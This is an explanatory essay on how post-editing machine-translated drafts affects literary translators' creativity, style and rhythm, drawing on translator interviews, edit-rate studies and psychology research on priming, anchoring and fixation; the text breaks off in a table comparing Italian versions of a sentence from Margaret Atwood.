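# How post-editing machine translation constrains a translator's creativity, style and sense of rhythm

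## What is post-editing, and how does it differ from translating from scratch?

In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine translation of the whole text against the original (the source text) until it is fit for use. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra's *A short guide to post-editing* describes it as an established task on the professional translation market. It came later to novels and short stories, where literary translators still dispute its place. In translation from scratch, the older method, the translator works from the source text without a machine translation. Many studies call this "human translation" (HT), a slightly misleading name because post-editing also takes a lot of human work.

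### Translating a book from scratch

Researchers commonly divide a translator's work into three phases. The translation scholar Borg, who followed a single literary translation into Maltese as it was produced, calls them pre-drafting, drafting and post-drafting. In pre-drafting, the translator reads the book and gets to know its voice. Drafting ends with a complete first version. In post-drafting, which can take many rounds, the translator mostly rereads and repairs the existing text.

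The translator Daniel Hahn kept a public diary while translating *Never Did the Fire*, a novel by the Chilean writer Diamela Eltit, into English. The entries span three and a half months, according to Poets & Writers' *Catching Fire*. He begins with a very fast draft of the whole book. A reader's blog, Stuck in Book's *Catching Fire by Daniel Hahn*, describes this draft as "unapologetically shoddy", full of "this/that" options and words still in Spanish. Hahn writes down two options so that he can choose between them later, when he can see which one fits the rest of the page.

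Translators sometimes choose words for their sound. In *Frontists Stalinist murderers*, an extract from the diary, Hahn worries over how to translate "Frentista, estalinista, asesina loca." He wants the English to have as many echoing letters and syllables as the Spanish, which he suggests readers try aloud. The task is harder because the phrase is praised in the novel's next lines for its perfect syllables. His draft leaves the Spanish in square brackets. The published version is "Stalinist, extremist, crazy killer bitch." It reverses the first two terms, replaces the literal "frontist" with "extremist", and adds "bitch", which is not in the Spanish but restores the feminine gender of "asesina loca".

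Hahn's papers give an idea of how many rounds of revision such a book takes. The University of East Anglia's archive entry, *Jámas el Fuego Nunca / Never did the Fire*, lists an opening draft, three full drafts, two sets of proofs and two leaves of "DE answers", presumably Eltit's replies to his questions. Before the book goes to print, an editor also sends comments, and the translator accepts some and argues with others. In Slovenia, language revisers correct the grammar and style of translations, usually without seeing the original (Macken, Vanroy and colleagues, 2022, *Literary translation as a three-stage process*).

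### Post-editing step by step

In post-editing the first draft exists before the translator begins. Macken and colleagues documented a real commercial job, the Dutch translation of an English novel of 68,762 words by the book-translation company Nuanxed. It went like this:

1. DeepL, an online translation system, produced a Dutch version of the novel.
2. A translation program split the text into segments, here single sentences, and displayed each English sentence beside its machine translation. That machine translation is the *proposal*.
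3. The post-editor went through the book segment by segment, and accepted, changed or replaced each proposal.
4. A second translator, the reviser, received the result as a Word document and read it mainly as a Dutch text, turning to the English only where something seemed to need it.

In one sentence of the first chapter, DeepL misplaced the phrase "with an excited smile" and used a verb meaning "glitter" where the English had "glimpse". The post-editor corrected both mistakes, replaced one word with a synonym, and changed "the red of Rudolph's nose" to "Rudolph's red nose". The reviser, who was not working through the English and Dutch sentence by sentence, made more drastic changes, splitting the long sentence and rewriting its last clause to follow the English less closely. The researchers also checked the first 200 segments of the machine's draft and found 275 errors, but 55 segments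 had none, so the post-editor had no outright mistake to correct in roughly a quarter of them.

Post-editing jobs vary in how the text is divided and how many times the translator goes through it. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022), in *Creativity in translation*, gave their translators whole paragraphs as segments. Dorst, Nas and Zeven (2026), in *Metaphors in Literary Post-Editing*, note that translators often get the machine's draft as an unsegmented, editable Word file. Kolb (2023), in *Recent research on AI for literary translation*, describes a book from Brazilian Portuguese whose German post-editor went through the whole text at least six times and, much like a traditional translator, was responsible for every aspect of the final version.

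Post-editing therefore differs from translating from scratch in how the work starts, rather than in how quick or patient it is. Kolb describes translators who work from scratch as building up the meaning of words, phrases and scenes as they read the original, whereas the machine's draft gives post-editors a ready-made interpretation. The draft also gives them one finished wording for each sentence, at a stage when Hahn's own draft still had two possible words separated by a slash.

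Clients order post-editing in two grades. Light post-editing corrects what is wrong or incomprehensible but leaves clumsy wording that a reader can follow. Full post-editing aims for the standard of a good translation from scratch, including its style. In the sentence about Rudolph, a light post-editor would have replaced the wrong verb and probably moved the misplaced phrase, but would have kept "the red of Rudolph's nose". A publisher who wants to sell a novel needs full post-editing. Macken and colleagues say that studies of post-edited texts are difficult to compare partly because researchers have not always asked for the same grade.

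### The systems that produce the draft

Early translation programs followed rules that linguists wrote by hand. Around the early 2000s, these gave way to statistical programs, which worked out likely translations from large collections of existing ones. Neural networks replaced those in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell explains in The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough To Translate Literature?* (2025). Two kinds of neural system now matter for translating books.

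Developers train neural machine translation (NMT) systems specifically on texts paired with their translations. The versions of DeepL and Google Translate that researchers have tested on literature are NMT systems. Developers can also adapt such a system to fiction. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral used a Dutch system trained on 500 English novels and their Dutch translations, about five million sentence pairs. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is a general text generator trained on far more text, most of it unrelated to translation, and it translates when a user asks it to.

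An NMT system has typically handled one sentence at a time, while an LLM can take in a long passage at once and accepts instructions from the translator. In IBPA Independent's *What AI Means for the Future of Literary Translation*, James Hadley, who directs the literary translation centre at Trinity College Dublin, says a usable request may run to hundreds or even thousands of words, with details of the audience, the style, and what to do with puns or long sentences.

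In a study by Dorst and colleagues, an LLM's drafts needed about as much correction as those from other machine translation systems. Six recent graduates post-edited three extracts from a spy novel, 798 words in all, using drafts by DeepL, Google Translate and ChatGPT. They made 553 edits to DeepL's drafts, 525 to ChatGPT's and 523 to Google's. But ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and its only instruction was a one-line request for a Dutch translation, so the result is a poor guide to what a current model would produce with careful instructions.

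### Edit rate

To find out how far a translator has moved away from a proposal, researchers compute an edit rate. An edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of a word, or the move of a run of words to another place. The edit rate is the smallest number of edits that turns one version into the other, divided by the length in words. Studies call it TER (translation edit rate), or HTER when the comparison is with a human's corrected version. Here is an invented proposal of ten words, with two ways of editing it:

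| Version | Text | Edits | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The old man closed the door and went to bed. | – | – |
| Cautious edit | The old man shut the door and crept to bed. | 2 | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
| Freer edit | The old man bolted his door and turned in early. | 5 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 |

Many studies multiply the figure by 100. A lower figure means that the two versions are closer.

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral had professional literary translators put a short story by Kurt Vonnegut into Catalan and Dutch. Each translator post-edited one half and translated the other from scratch. The post-edited passages differed from the machine's version by an average of 55 points in Catalan and 42 in Dutch, compared with 62 and 59 for the passages translated from scratch. Even without a machine draft to look at, the translators did not come near 100, because any two competent translations of a sentence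 share many words. The gap between the two ways of working, 7 points in Catalan and 17 in Dutch, may reflect the draft's influence. In the Nuanxed job, Macken and colleagues measured about 22 points between DeepL's draft and the post-edited chapter, and about 36 after the reviser had finished. That looks much closer to the machine's version, but the text and the system were different, and nobody translated the same chapter from scratch.

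Edit rate also gives every edit the same weight. Moving an entire clause counts as one edit, and so does swapping "closed" for "shut".

### What counts as creative

In everyday speech, creativity means originality. Psychologists also require the new thing to be useful, and translation scholars have followed them. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral define creativity in translation as novelty combined with acceptability. An acceptable solution respects what the source text says and works for readers in the new language.

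Novelty alone does not make a translation creative, because it is too easy to achieve. A translator could write brilliant sentences that ignore the author, and a machine could do the same by accident. Translation systems sometimes produce hallucinations, which are output with no connection to the source. If a system translated "He shut the door" as "The sea had been green for years", the sentence would score highly on a measure of novelty.

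One post-edited line from the Vonnegut story meets the condition of novelty but not that of acceptability. In the original, a character asks, "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" The machine translated "shoes" literally into Catalan. The post-edited version is "Qui estaria content al meu lloc?", which means "Who would be happy in my place?" All three Catalan reviewers classed "in my place" as a creative shift, that is, a solution that departs from the literal wording by making it more abstract, more concrete or simply different. However, the post-edited version omits the "not", so the question means the opposite of the original. One reviewer marked this as a major mistranslation, and all three restored the negative.

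### Post-editing in publishing, 2025 and 2026

*To MT or not to MT* (Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas, 2025) reports that publishers who defend post-editing usually do so for genres they consider less literary, such as crime and romance. The Stockholm company Nuanxed works mainly in those two genres and has translated over 1,000 books since 2021, according to its Frankfurter Buchmesse profile, *Nuanxed AB*. Each book starts as a text "pre-translated by AI", which translators then "retranslate and edit" in the company's own software before copy-editors see it. This is post-editing, because the translator corrects a machine draft. Nuanxed's chief executive, however, told The Markup that "a combination of editing and translating" would be a fairer description, and IBPA Independent places the company among those that leave the translator in control and treat AI as one tool among several.

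Amazon's Kindle Translate, a service for authors who publish their own e-books, uses machine translation with an automatic quality check and no post-editing. According to an updated announcement by Amazon (2025), by June 2026 it translated between English and five other European languages, and thousands of authors had used it. The steps in Amazon's *Getting Started with Kindle Translate* include no human translator. The author picks the languages and a price, and the translation arrives within a day. Authors can look at the translation before publication, but Amazon's *Beta* help page rules out "direct editing of the translated text".

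It is hard to tell how much post-editing goes on elsewhere. Lionbridge, a language-services company, recruits post-editors specifically for books (*Book Post Editing Evaluation*). A founder of GlobeScribe said in Publishers Weekly's *AI Translation Race Accelerates* (2025) that the five biggest publishers were running trials and avoiding publicity, but his firm sells AI translation, so he has an interest in people believing this.

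### The claim

Many literary translators who have tried post-editing object both to the mistakes in the machine's draft and to the way it changes what they are able to write. They say that once they have read the machine's wording, they struggle to think of another (psychologists study related effects as priming, anchoring and fixation). They also say that a post-edited book is less inventive, weaker in rhythm and coherence, and less recognisably the work of one translator than the book the same person would have written alone. Finally, they say that the choice of words is no longer fully theirs, because the machine has made a first choice and the fee or the deadline may leave little room to undo it.

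Each part of the argument could be true or false independently of the others. The machine's suggestion could stick in the translator's mind and do no harm if it was good. And a tired translator with a week left could write flat prose even if the machine's wording wasn't especially hard to put out of mind.

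## What do translators say a machine proposal does to them?

After the Vonnegut experiment, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral interviewed the four translators by video call, along with five other literary translators who had reviewed the results. Each of the four had translated at least fifteen novels and had just worked on the same story with and without machine translation. They clearly preferred translating from scratch, for much the same reasons that other translators have given before and since.

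### Getting stuck on the machine's wording

One translator compared the machine proposal to a "corset". The translators said it had "primed or conditioned" them, and that they found it hard to "step out" even when they changed it. One said, "it's so easy to be fooled by a translation that is already there". They might read a proposal, think "this is all right", and keep a sentence that isn't "genuine".

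This complaint is separate from the one about mistakes. A competent translator will usually notice a blunder like the literal "shoes" in the Catalan draft, but it is much easier to let through a correct sentence that they would never have written alone.

The translators also said that they pay attention to the rhythm and musicality of a passage when they translate from scratch, and that post-editing is never like that. One said the post-edited text was more like a statement of facts than a story. Because they worked on a small piece of text at a time, they often lost the style and coherence of the whole.

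The six editors of the spy novel in the study by Dorst and colleagues were much earlier in their careers. All had specialised in literary translation at Leiden University, taken a course in translation technology, and worked as translators for no more than five years. Half had post-edited professionally. Each came to Leiden, edited the three extracts, one from each system, in a Word file, and then talked to two of the researchers.

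These editors said that they could not "unsee" the machine's solutions. One recalled an idiom that the machine had apparently got wrong, and said it was a struggle to find correct Dutch for it "because I had already been primed". Asked about metaphors that the systems had translated too literally, an editor said that they "definitely stood out", but that the right solution was often hard to find "because I got stuck in that track". Sometimes, then, the editors knew that a phrase was wrong and still couldn't replace it.

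The translators also began to doubt their own Dutch. They kept suspecting that something was off, but they could not say how they would have put it themselves, or whether the machine's phrase might be acceptable Dutch after all.

Dorst and colleagues sorted what the editors said into 280 coded remarks. These are some of the categories:

| What the editors said | Remarks | Editors who said it |
|---|---|---|
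| They doubted their own language skills | 22 | 5 of 6 |
| Post-editing was more work than translating from scratch | 17 | 6 of 6 |
| The machine's draft was good enough to edit | 17 | 3 of 6 |
| Post-editing was slower | 15 | 4 of 6 |
| It limited their creativity | 14 | 6 of 6 |
| They lacked context | 8 | 5 of 6 |
| It was fun | 5 | 5 of 6 |
| The system had translated a metaphor well | 3 | 3 of 6 |
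| Post-editing was faster | 1 | 1 of 6 |

The middle column counts passages of talk, so one editor with a strong grievance can raise a count a lot. One person made half of the remarks about creativity, and another made seven of the 22 about doubt. The last column is a better guide because it counts editors. All six said at least once that post-editing limited their creativity. Only one said that it was faster, although the researchers give no timings to check this claim.

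### What the editors changed

The same study lets us compare what the editors said with what they did. The researchers were interested in metaphors but didn't tell the editors until late in the interview. They defined metaphor broadly, including everyday figurative words such as "sources" and "snapped" as well as longer expressions like "broke their word". The three extracts contained 69 metaphors by this definition, and each editor changed between 36% and 59% of the machine's versions.

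The six editors each changed between 54% and 71% of the 28 metaphors made of several words, but only between 24% and 51% of the 41 single-word metaphors. The longer metaphors were ordinary English idioms in their usual form, so rarity can't explain why the systems failed on them.

In one sentence, a character refuses to let an American "get under his skin". All three systems translated this too literally, and one produced something like "without letting the American crawl under his skin". All six editors changed it, each in a different way. In one version the character gives the American no chance to get hold of him, in another he is insensitive to the American's nagging, and in a third he gives the American no chance to work on his nerves.

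This counts against a strong reading of what the editors said. They could abandon a proposal when it was plainly unusable, and they found different solutions. But the researchers did not assess how good the six solutions were or how long each took to find.

Other editing decisions are harder to explain. DeepL translated "breaking cyphers" with the wrong verb and a noun that does not exist in Dutch. One editor left the phrase unchanged, while another complained in the interview about a near-identical translation. The editor who made the most changes replaced a correct Dutch word for "substantial" with "incredibly successful".

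Dorst and colleagues offer several explanations besides getting stuck for why an editor might leave an error in. The editor may not have noticed it, may not have cared enough to fix it given the poor draft and the usual pay, or may have thought readers would enjoy an odd image. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, or between changes that Dutch required and changes of taste. Nobody translated the extracts from scratch for comparison.

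The editors who complained most did not make the fewest edits. The editor who remarked seven times on limited creativity made 265 edits, almost exactly the group average. The one who made the most edits, 389, also made nine of the 17 remarks that the draft was good enough to work with. With six people this may mean very little, but it suggests that the number of edits is a poor measure of how free an editor feels.

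### Faster with the draft, happier without it

Translators made similar complaints when neural systems were new. In *Translators’ Perceptions of Literary Post-editing using Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Moorkens, Toral and colleagues had six professionals translate the first chapter of *Warbreaker*, a fantasy novel by Brandon Sanderson, into Catalan. Working in batches of ten sentences, they translated a third of the batches from scratch, post-edited a neural system's draft for another third, and post-edited an older statistical system's draft for the rest. Both systems were trained on novels.

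All six translators worked faster with the neural draft, but they still preferred to translate from scratch. The researchers asked one of them, who had saved 32% of the time and 28% of the keystrokes, whether knowing this changed that preference. The translator replied that the neural system would be useful in a hurry or for a repetitive text, but that they would still rather start from scratch on "a more creative job" if they had enough time.

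Some of their explanations resemble those in the later studies. One translator said that when working from scratch "you structure yourself the way you want to translate", whereas post-editing means "less creativity". Another worried about settling for "a solution that is not the optimal". The most experienced, who had translated about a hundred novels, felt inclined to respect the machine's version more than it deserved, and said an empty text box offered "the freedom not to translate too close to the source".

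Some of that respect may have come from the instructions. The researchers encouraged the translators to keep the machine's output where possible, although they could delete proposals they thought too poor. The software also presented the novel one sentence at a time, which the same veteran called "translation in the darkness". A translator who followed those guidelines would have felt some constraint whatever the machine had written. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can save time and still dislike the method, but weaker evidence about what the proposal alone does to them.

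### Two texts to deal with

Three literary translators in Germany founded the project Kollektive Intelligenz ("Collective Intelligence") in 2022, with public funding. Fourteen professionals took part in its trial, using DeepL on extracts from a non-fiction book and a popular novel. According to Übersetzen (2023), the journal of the German literary translators' association, they tried six ways of working, from simple post-editing to specialised translation software.

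Förster, in *The Literary Translation*, describes three effects that came out of the trial. He is one of the project's founders.

- The *fatigue effect* comes from having two texts to deal with. A translator normally has one text to answer to, the original. A post-editor has to keep reading both the original and the machine's version, and comparing them takes time and effort.
- The *priming effect* is the one that the Catalan and Dutch translators describe. The finished text follows the machine's version in its vocabulary and in how its sentences are built.
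- The *obstacle effect* occurs when the machine's text becomes so obtrusive that it takes the place of the original in the translator's mind.

André Hansen, another of the founders, concluded that the machine's draft makes it harder for literary translators to absorb the source text and rewrite it creatively in their own language, which he sees as their job. If he is right, the draft interferes with how a translator reads the book, and replacing every word of the draft afterwards may not undo that.

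Förster also wrote the article in *Übersetzen*, so the two accounts are not independent. Both summarise what fourteen people reported rather than quoting them. Still, the fatigue effect fits what others have said. One translator in the Vonnegut study found improving the machine's text a bigger effort "cognitively and technically and creatively" than translating. The veteran in the *Warbreaker* experiment liked translating even the easy sentences from scratch, because they offered a rest after the difficult ones. A machine that takes over the easy sentences would leave such a translator with less time to recover.

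The Swiss authors' association gave five test translators various tasks with AI tools. Its managing director, Cornelia Mechler, describes the trial in Pro Helvetia's *Artificial intelligence in literary translation* and says that each decision began with a "negotiation with the machine" over how far to intervene. One of the five had to edit the machine's translation without seeing the original. This translator reported feeling the least free of the group, and didn't dare to move away from the machine's text for fear of losing touch with a book they knew only through it.

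For that reason, a post-editor might stay close to a proposal even when they have ideas of their own. The situation was artificial, since post-editors normally have the original beside them. But a post-editor who mostly reads the machine's version and only glances at the source may face a milder form of the same problem.

Hans-Christian Oeser, who had been translating from English into German for forty years, spoke about post-editing under his own name in an interview in Counterpoint's *Duel with DeepL* (2020). Kenny and Winters had asked him to post-edit an excerpt for *Machine translation, ethics and the literary translator’s voice* so that they could study the effect on his style. He attributed his slow move from typewriter to computer to "innate conservatism". After the experiment he still planned to use machine translation, but "only to spot-check and not over a wide area of text", as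 Kolb quotes him. Kolb also mentions a later study in which he post-edited a full novel.

### Proposals that helped

The same interviews contain a fair amount of praise. A participant in the Vonnegut study said the system "came up with quite a nice proposal" that the participant might not have thought of unaided. Another remark was that the output was "a lot better than I had expected". One translator already used machine translation to generate ideas, though in moderation, so as not to "intoxicate your brain".

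The first of these remarks describes the opposite of getting stuck, because the proposal gave the translator one more option. Translators usually complain that proposals take options away. Both could easily happen to the same person on the same page. Seeing a proposed pun does no harm to a translator who has no idea for one, but it may stop a translator who was about to think of something better.

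Less experienced translators also had praise. Five of the six Leiden graduates said at some point that the task was fun, three picked out a metaphor they thought the machine had handled well, and three said the draft was good enough to work from.

The strongest defence of post-editing comes from a translator in the *Warbreaker* experiment who had been doing it for four years, longer than anyone else in the group. The machine "gives you a draft translation" that "you just need to fix and polish", the translator said. It also saved the effort of working out what the English meant, because the translator could get the sense from the Catalan. The translator was glad of this help, but it worries Hansen, who wants translators to take in the original for themselves.

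Several participants in Kollektive Intelligenz also found uses for the machine. Some benefited just from the psychological effect of a page that already had words on it, while others used the output in place of their own rough draft. Förster adds that AI can serve as an extra source of inspiration for a sentence or a turn of phrase, but that this adds a stage to the work and doesn't speed it up. Hansen (2025) was still ambivalent in a presentation about the workflows the project had tested. One of his slides reads "All these workflows have flaws", followed in brackets by "Also some strengths".

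Some translators also doubt that this matters to readers. One of the four translators in the Vonnegut study expected a reader to find a post-edited version identical to one done "completely by me from scratch". A *Warbreaker* translator compared post-editing to pre-cooked food, which "always tastes the same". This translator thought that, depending on the author, the average reader of bestsellers would not notice the difference, but that a reader who cares about creativity and style would.

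The five reviewers of the Vonnegut story, who didn't know how each version had been produced, found the post-edited text less creative and too close to the English. They were surprised to learn that the same people had worked on it and on the version translated from scratch, and one had assumed the two were by different translators. Reviewers are trained to look for such things, so their reaction doesn't settle what an ordinary reader would think. But it suggests that translators can misjudge how much their own work has changed.

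### How far to trust these reports

Only about three dozen translators took part in these trials, and most were new to post-editing. Neither of the two Dutch translators in the Vonnegut study had done it before, nor had four of the six in the *Warbreaker* experiment. This was typical of the profession. Kolb cites a 2018 survey of 150 literary translators from 35 countries, in which only ten had ever used machine translation for a literary job. New tasks often feel awkward, and some of that awkwardness may wear off with practice.

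Some also disliked the tool before they started. One of the Dutch translators said beforehand that he did not like using machine translation because the proposals were poor, and he later gave the system the lowest rating. Half of the *Warbreaker* group said in advance that they didn't use it and would prefer not to. The setting of the interviews might also have influenced the answers. The researchers in Leiden were asking graduates of their own university whether machine translation was suitable for literature, and a literary translator would probably find it more comfortable to say no.

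Prejudice and inexperience can't explain all the complaints, however. The only one of the six *Warbreaker* translators who reported using and liking machine translation also said that the neural draft "makes you a bit lazy" and that "you don't feel like changing too many things". The colleague with four years of post-editing, who was pleased to have a draft to polish, thought that in the finished text "the machine interpretation is still there". These two had the least reason to complain, which makes their testimony more persuasive than that of colleagues who objected from the start.

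Where researchers also recorded the work, the records often didn't match what translators said about their effort. The translators of the Vonnegut story felt that post-editing took more mental and technical effort than translating from scratch, but they typed less than half as much when post-editing (about 91 keystrokes per paragraph, compared with 194) and paused less often. They also felt that post-editing was faster, but on average it took almost exactly as long, because the Catalan pair were quicker with the draft and the Dutch pair were slower. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suggest that effort may feel lighter when it is enjoyable. Two of the *Warbreaker* translators similarly said that translating from scratch took less effort, though it had taken more keystrokes.

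Translators' central complaint is "I couldn't think of another way to put it." A translator who says this is probably right about what happened, but can't know whether a better phrase would have come to mind with no proposal on the screen, since translators working from scratch get stuck too.

A translator may stay close to the draft for reasons other than a lack of ideas. The two Dutch translators of the Vonnegut story thought less of the machine's output than the Catalan pair did, yet changed it less. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral wonder whether the Dutch translators, being new to post-editing, felt they were supposed to keep as much as they could and became frustrated as a result. If so, their understanding of the job held them back, and clearer instructions might have helped.

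Most of the systems these translators used, including the version of ChatGPT in the Leiden study, are also several years old. More recently, *Extending CREAMT*, by Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, found that post-editing drafts by large language models significantly reduced editing time for professional literary translators. Better drafts would presumably remove some of the frustration over clumsy idioms, but they might not help with the complaint about sentences that are "all right", since a better system produces more of them.

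The complaint is older than neural translation. Moorkens and colleagues cite earlier research on translation memories, which store sentences that human translators have already translated and offer those translations when a similar sentence comes up. Translators called these memories a "barrier to creativity" and said that they could make people lazy. In 2007 the translation scholar Lynne Bowker wrote that a translator who sees a complete sentence may find it hard to "think of a different way of expressing that notion". The translators of the Vonnegut story similarly said that any translation they had read beforehand "gets stuck in your head". If they are right, a human colleague's draft would have a similar effect, but post-editing is distinctive in giving the translator such a draft for every sentence of the book.

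## Why is a proposal hard to step away from?

Psychologists have several distinct explanations for why people stay close to something they have just seen. A post-editor may use the machine's word because it comes to mind first. They may stop editing as soon as the sentence is passable, look for another phrase and fail to find one, or never look at all. The machine's wording stays on the page in every case, so a reader can't tell from the finished translation which one happened. Most of the classic experiments didn't involve translation, so applying them to post-editing takes some guesswork.

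### Priming

Priming makes people more likely to reuse a word or structure they have just encountered. In a famous 1971 demonstration with single words, David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed people two strings of letters and asked whether both were real words. People answered faster when the words were related, such as "bread" and "butter".

Sentence structure carries over too. In 1986 Kathryn Bock had people repeat a sentence aloud and then describe an unrelated picture. English often allows two patterns for the same event, such as "a man reads a story to a boy" and "a man reads a boy a story". People tended to choose the pattern they had just repeated, even though the words were new. The effect also crosses languages. In 2004 Robert Hartsuiker, Martin Pickering and Eline Veltkamp reported that Spanish-English bilinguals who had just heard a passive sentence in Spanish used more passives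 when they described the next picture in English.

The bilingual result complicates the case against post-editing, because the original also primes translators who work from scratch. An English passive already makes a passive more likely in the translation. A literal machine draft then repeats the structure in the target language and supplies the words, so it primes the post-editor a second time in much the same way. If priming is the mechanism, post-editing should strengthen an existing tendency rather than create a new one.

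Priming also makes one word easier to recall without blocking the others. A primed post-editor would use the machine's vocabulary somewhat more often, perhaps even a page later, in a sentence where the machine had suggested something else. The usual edit rate can't measure this effect, because it compares each sentence only with the machine's proposal for that sentence.

Researchers often cite *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) as evidence of priming in post-editing. Green, Heer and Manning hired 16 translators for each of three languages (Arabic, French and German) through a freelance website. The translators worked on 27 sentences from four English Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as schizophrenia and the flag of Japan. Each translated some randomly chosen sentences from scratch and the rest with a Google Translate suggestion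 already in the text box. They couldn't see the whole article or return to a sentence after submitting it, and the program submitted whatever they had written after three minutes without a keystroke.

To test for priming, the researchers counted the edits needed to turn Google's suggestion into each finished translation. In all three languages, post-edited sentences were clearly closer to the suggestion than sentences translated from scratch.

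That is good evidence that the suggestion influenced the result, but it doesn't show priming in Bock's sense, since a translator who keeps a phrase because it is correct will also end up closer to the machine. In one of the French examples, a sentence about the symptoms of schizophrenia mentions "loss of train of thought", which Google translated as "la perte d'un train de la pensée", using the word for a railway train. The post-editor replaced "train" with "fil" (thread), the normal French image, and made a singular pronoun and its verb plural. The post-editor left the rest of the printed passage unchanged, but may have had other ideas for it and seen no reason to use them.

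Green and colleagues also had online raters compare the translations in pairs. The raters preferred the post-edited ones in all three languages, though the difference was smallest in German. The raters weren't experts, and encyclopedia articles don't require much style. Still, anyone who cites this experiment against post-editing has to explain why raters preferred the translations that stayed closer to the machine output.

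### Anchoring

Anchoring means starting from a given point and staying too close to it. In the best-known experiment, described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then judged whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and estimated the true figure. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

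Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people adjust from the starting number but don't adjust enough. In a common version of the idea, they stop at the first value that seems plausible. A post-editor who worked this way would stop correcting a sentence once nothing in it was wrong. The result would be the acceptable sentence closest to the machine's, and a different machine would have led the same person to a different sentence. The sentence in which the old man "closed the door and went to bed" needs no correction, so an anchored post-editor would leave it unchanged.

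This fits the translators' remark about sentences that are "all right" better than priming does. It also suggests that a low opinion of the machine offers little protection against its influence, because a wheel of fortune influenced people's answers about the United Nations even though the two are unrelated.

Anchoring is harder to establish in post-editing than in the experiments with numbers. The experimenters knew the true percentage, so they could tell that people had adjusted too little. Nobody has such a figure for how far a proposal is from a good translation. A low edit rate is a sign of anchoring only if a freer version would have been better, and someone has to judge that sentence by sentence.

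### Fixation

The editors in Leiden who knew that an idiom was wrong but couldn't find the right one were describing something closer to fixation, in which the first solution makes it harder to think of others.

A word puzzle shows the effect. Participants have to find one word that goes with "apple", "house" and "family", and the answer is "tree". In experiments by Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship, people who had earlier studied the pairs "apple-pie", "house-warming" and "family-secret" did worse on the puzzle than people who hadn't. They knew the word "tree", but the pairs they had studied came to mind instead.

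In *Design Fixation: A Cognitive Model* (1991), David Jansson and Smith gave final-year students and practising engineers practical design problems, including a car-mounted bicycle rack and a measuring device for blind cooks. Half of the participants also received a drawing of a possible solution, supposedly to show the required format. The drawings contained deliberate flaws that contradicted the brief, and designers who saw them tended to reproduce the flaws, even when told to avoid them. This is the most worrying result for post-editing because the designers were competent and the example was bad.

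Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, used more open-ended tasks. They gave 94 students 20 minutes to invent creatures for an imaginary planet and another 20 to invent new toys. Before each task, about half the students spent 90 seconds looking at three examples, which the researchers then took away. All three example creatures had four legs, two antennae and a tail. The figures below are average shares of each student's creatures.

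| Feature | Saw no examples | Saw three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 15% | 37% |
| Antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Four legs | 14% | 19% |

Both groups invented about three creatures per person, so the examples changed what the students drew without slowing them down. In a second experiment, 23 minutes of other work between the examples and the drawing did not significantly weaken the effect. In a third, students told to make their creatures very different from the examples borrowed just as much. Students told to imitate the examples borrowed more, so the others had not assumed that imitation was the task. Ward, Patterson and colleagues cite several later experiments in which people also copied recent examples despite instructions not to.

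Deciding to ignore the draft may therefore not help a post-editor much. Conditions in post-editing are also worse in one respect, because the proposal stays on the screen while the translator looks for an alternative.

However, a follow-up by Richard Marsh and colleagues, using the same kind of drawing task, found that examples did not reduce the number of unusual features in people's drawings. The borrowed features replaced common ones. If translation works the same way, a proposal mostly replaces routine phrases that the translator would otherwise have used, and the translator still comes up with the brilliant ones. That would be a much smaller loss than translators fear, but it would still matter in a novel, where most sentences consist of routine phrases and a translator's style lies partly in which ones they choose.

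Unlike someone inventing a creature, a translator also has an original to respect. A translator who keeps a feature of the machine's proposal may be keeping it because the original has it too.

### The missing search

Translation scholars also offer an explanation. Paul Kussmaul drew on psychology to divide creative translation into four phases, which Guerberof-Arenas and Toral summarise. In *preparation*, the translator works out what the source text means. In *incubation*, they search for ideas, which arrive in *illumination*. In *evaluation*, they check whether the ideas work. The phases can overlap or come in a different order.

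A translator who is given a proposal sees a possible translation before looking for one, and can start evaluating at once. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral conclude that the post-editor becomes "the evaluator and not the creator". One of the literary translators they interviewed said that in ordinary translation their first versions are "always quite crude", with "three or four different options" for a passage. A post-editor can still write down four options, but the task doesn't require it once the first one is acceptable.

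People in the word puzzle searched and failed, whereas a translator who is post-editing may never start searching. Translators who are stuck know it, but those who skipped the search may feel that the sentence went well, so interviews would pick up only part of the problem. This explanation also predicts that the damage will be greatest where the machine translation is decent, since a glaring error forces the translator to start looking.

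### Two sentences from Margaret Atwood

Examples from the study by Castaldo and colleagues show how differently a draft can end up. Four professional literary translators worked on parts of Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* in Italian. The passages rotated among them, so that one person translated each passage from scratch and others post-edited it. GPT-3.5, an early LLM, produced the drafts of both sentences below.

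The first sentence begins "But he hadn't wet his bed for a long time" and then adds a doubt, "or he didn't think he had." The machine translation follows the English step by step. It starts "Ma non aveva bagnato il letto da molto tempo" (but he had not wet the bed for a long time) and ends "o almeno non pensava di averlo fatto" (or at least he did not think he had done so).

The post-editor restructured this sentence, which now opens with "Eppure era da un pezzo che non bagnava il letto" (roughly "and yet it was a good while since he'd wet the bed") and closes with "o almeno così credeva" ("or at least so he believed"). The length of time has moved to the front, the stiff ending is gone, and the sentence sounds like someone talking. Castaldo and colleagues list it as having a low edit rate, but that doesn't fit the versions they print, which share only a few words.

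When a post-edited translation shares wording with the machine's draft, the machine may have influenced the translator, or Italians may just tend to put it that way. For example, the post-editor wrote "o almeno" ("or at least") where the English has only "or". The "at least" was already in the draft, but the colleague who translated the sentence from scratch also wrote "o almeno", and the two translators' sentences were almost identical.

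The second sentence is "Some cheap do-it-yourself enlightenment handbook, Nirvana for halfwits." These are the openings of the two versions that involved the machine, and the whole of the third:

| Version | Italian | Literally |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Una specie di manuale economico per l'illuminazione fai-da-te… | A kind of inexpensive manual for do-it-yourself enlightenment… |
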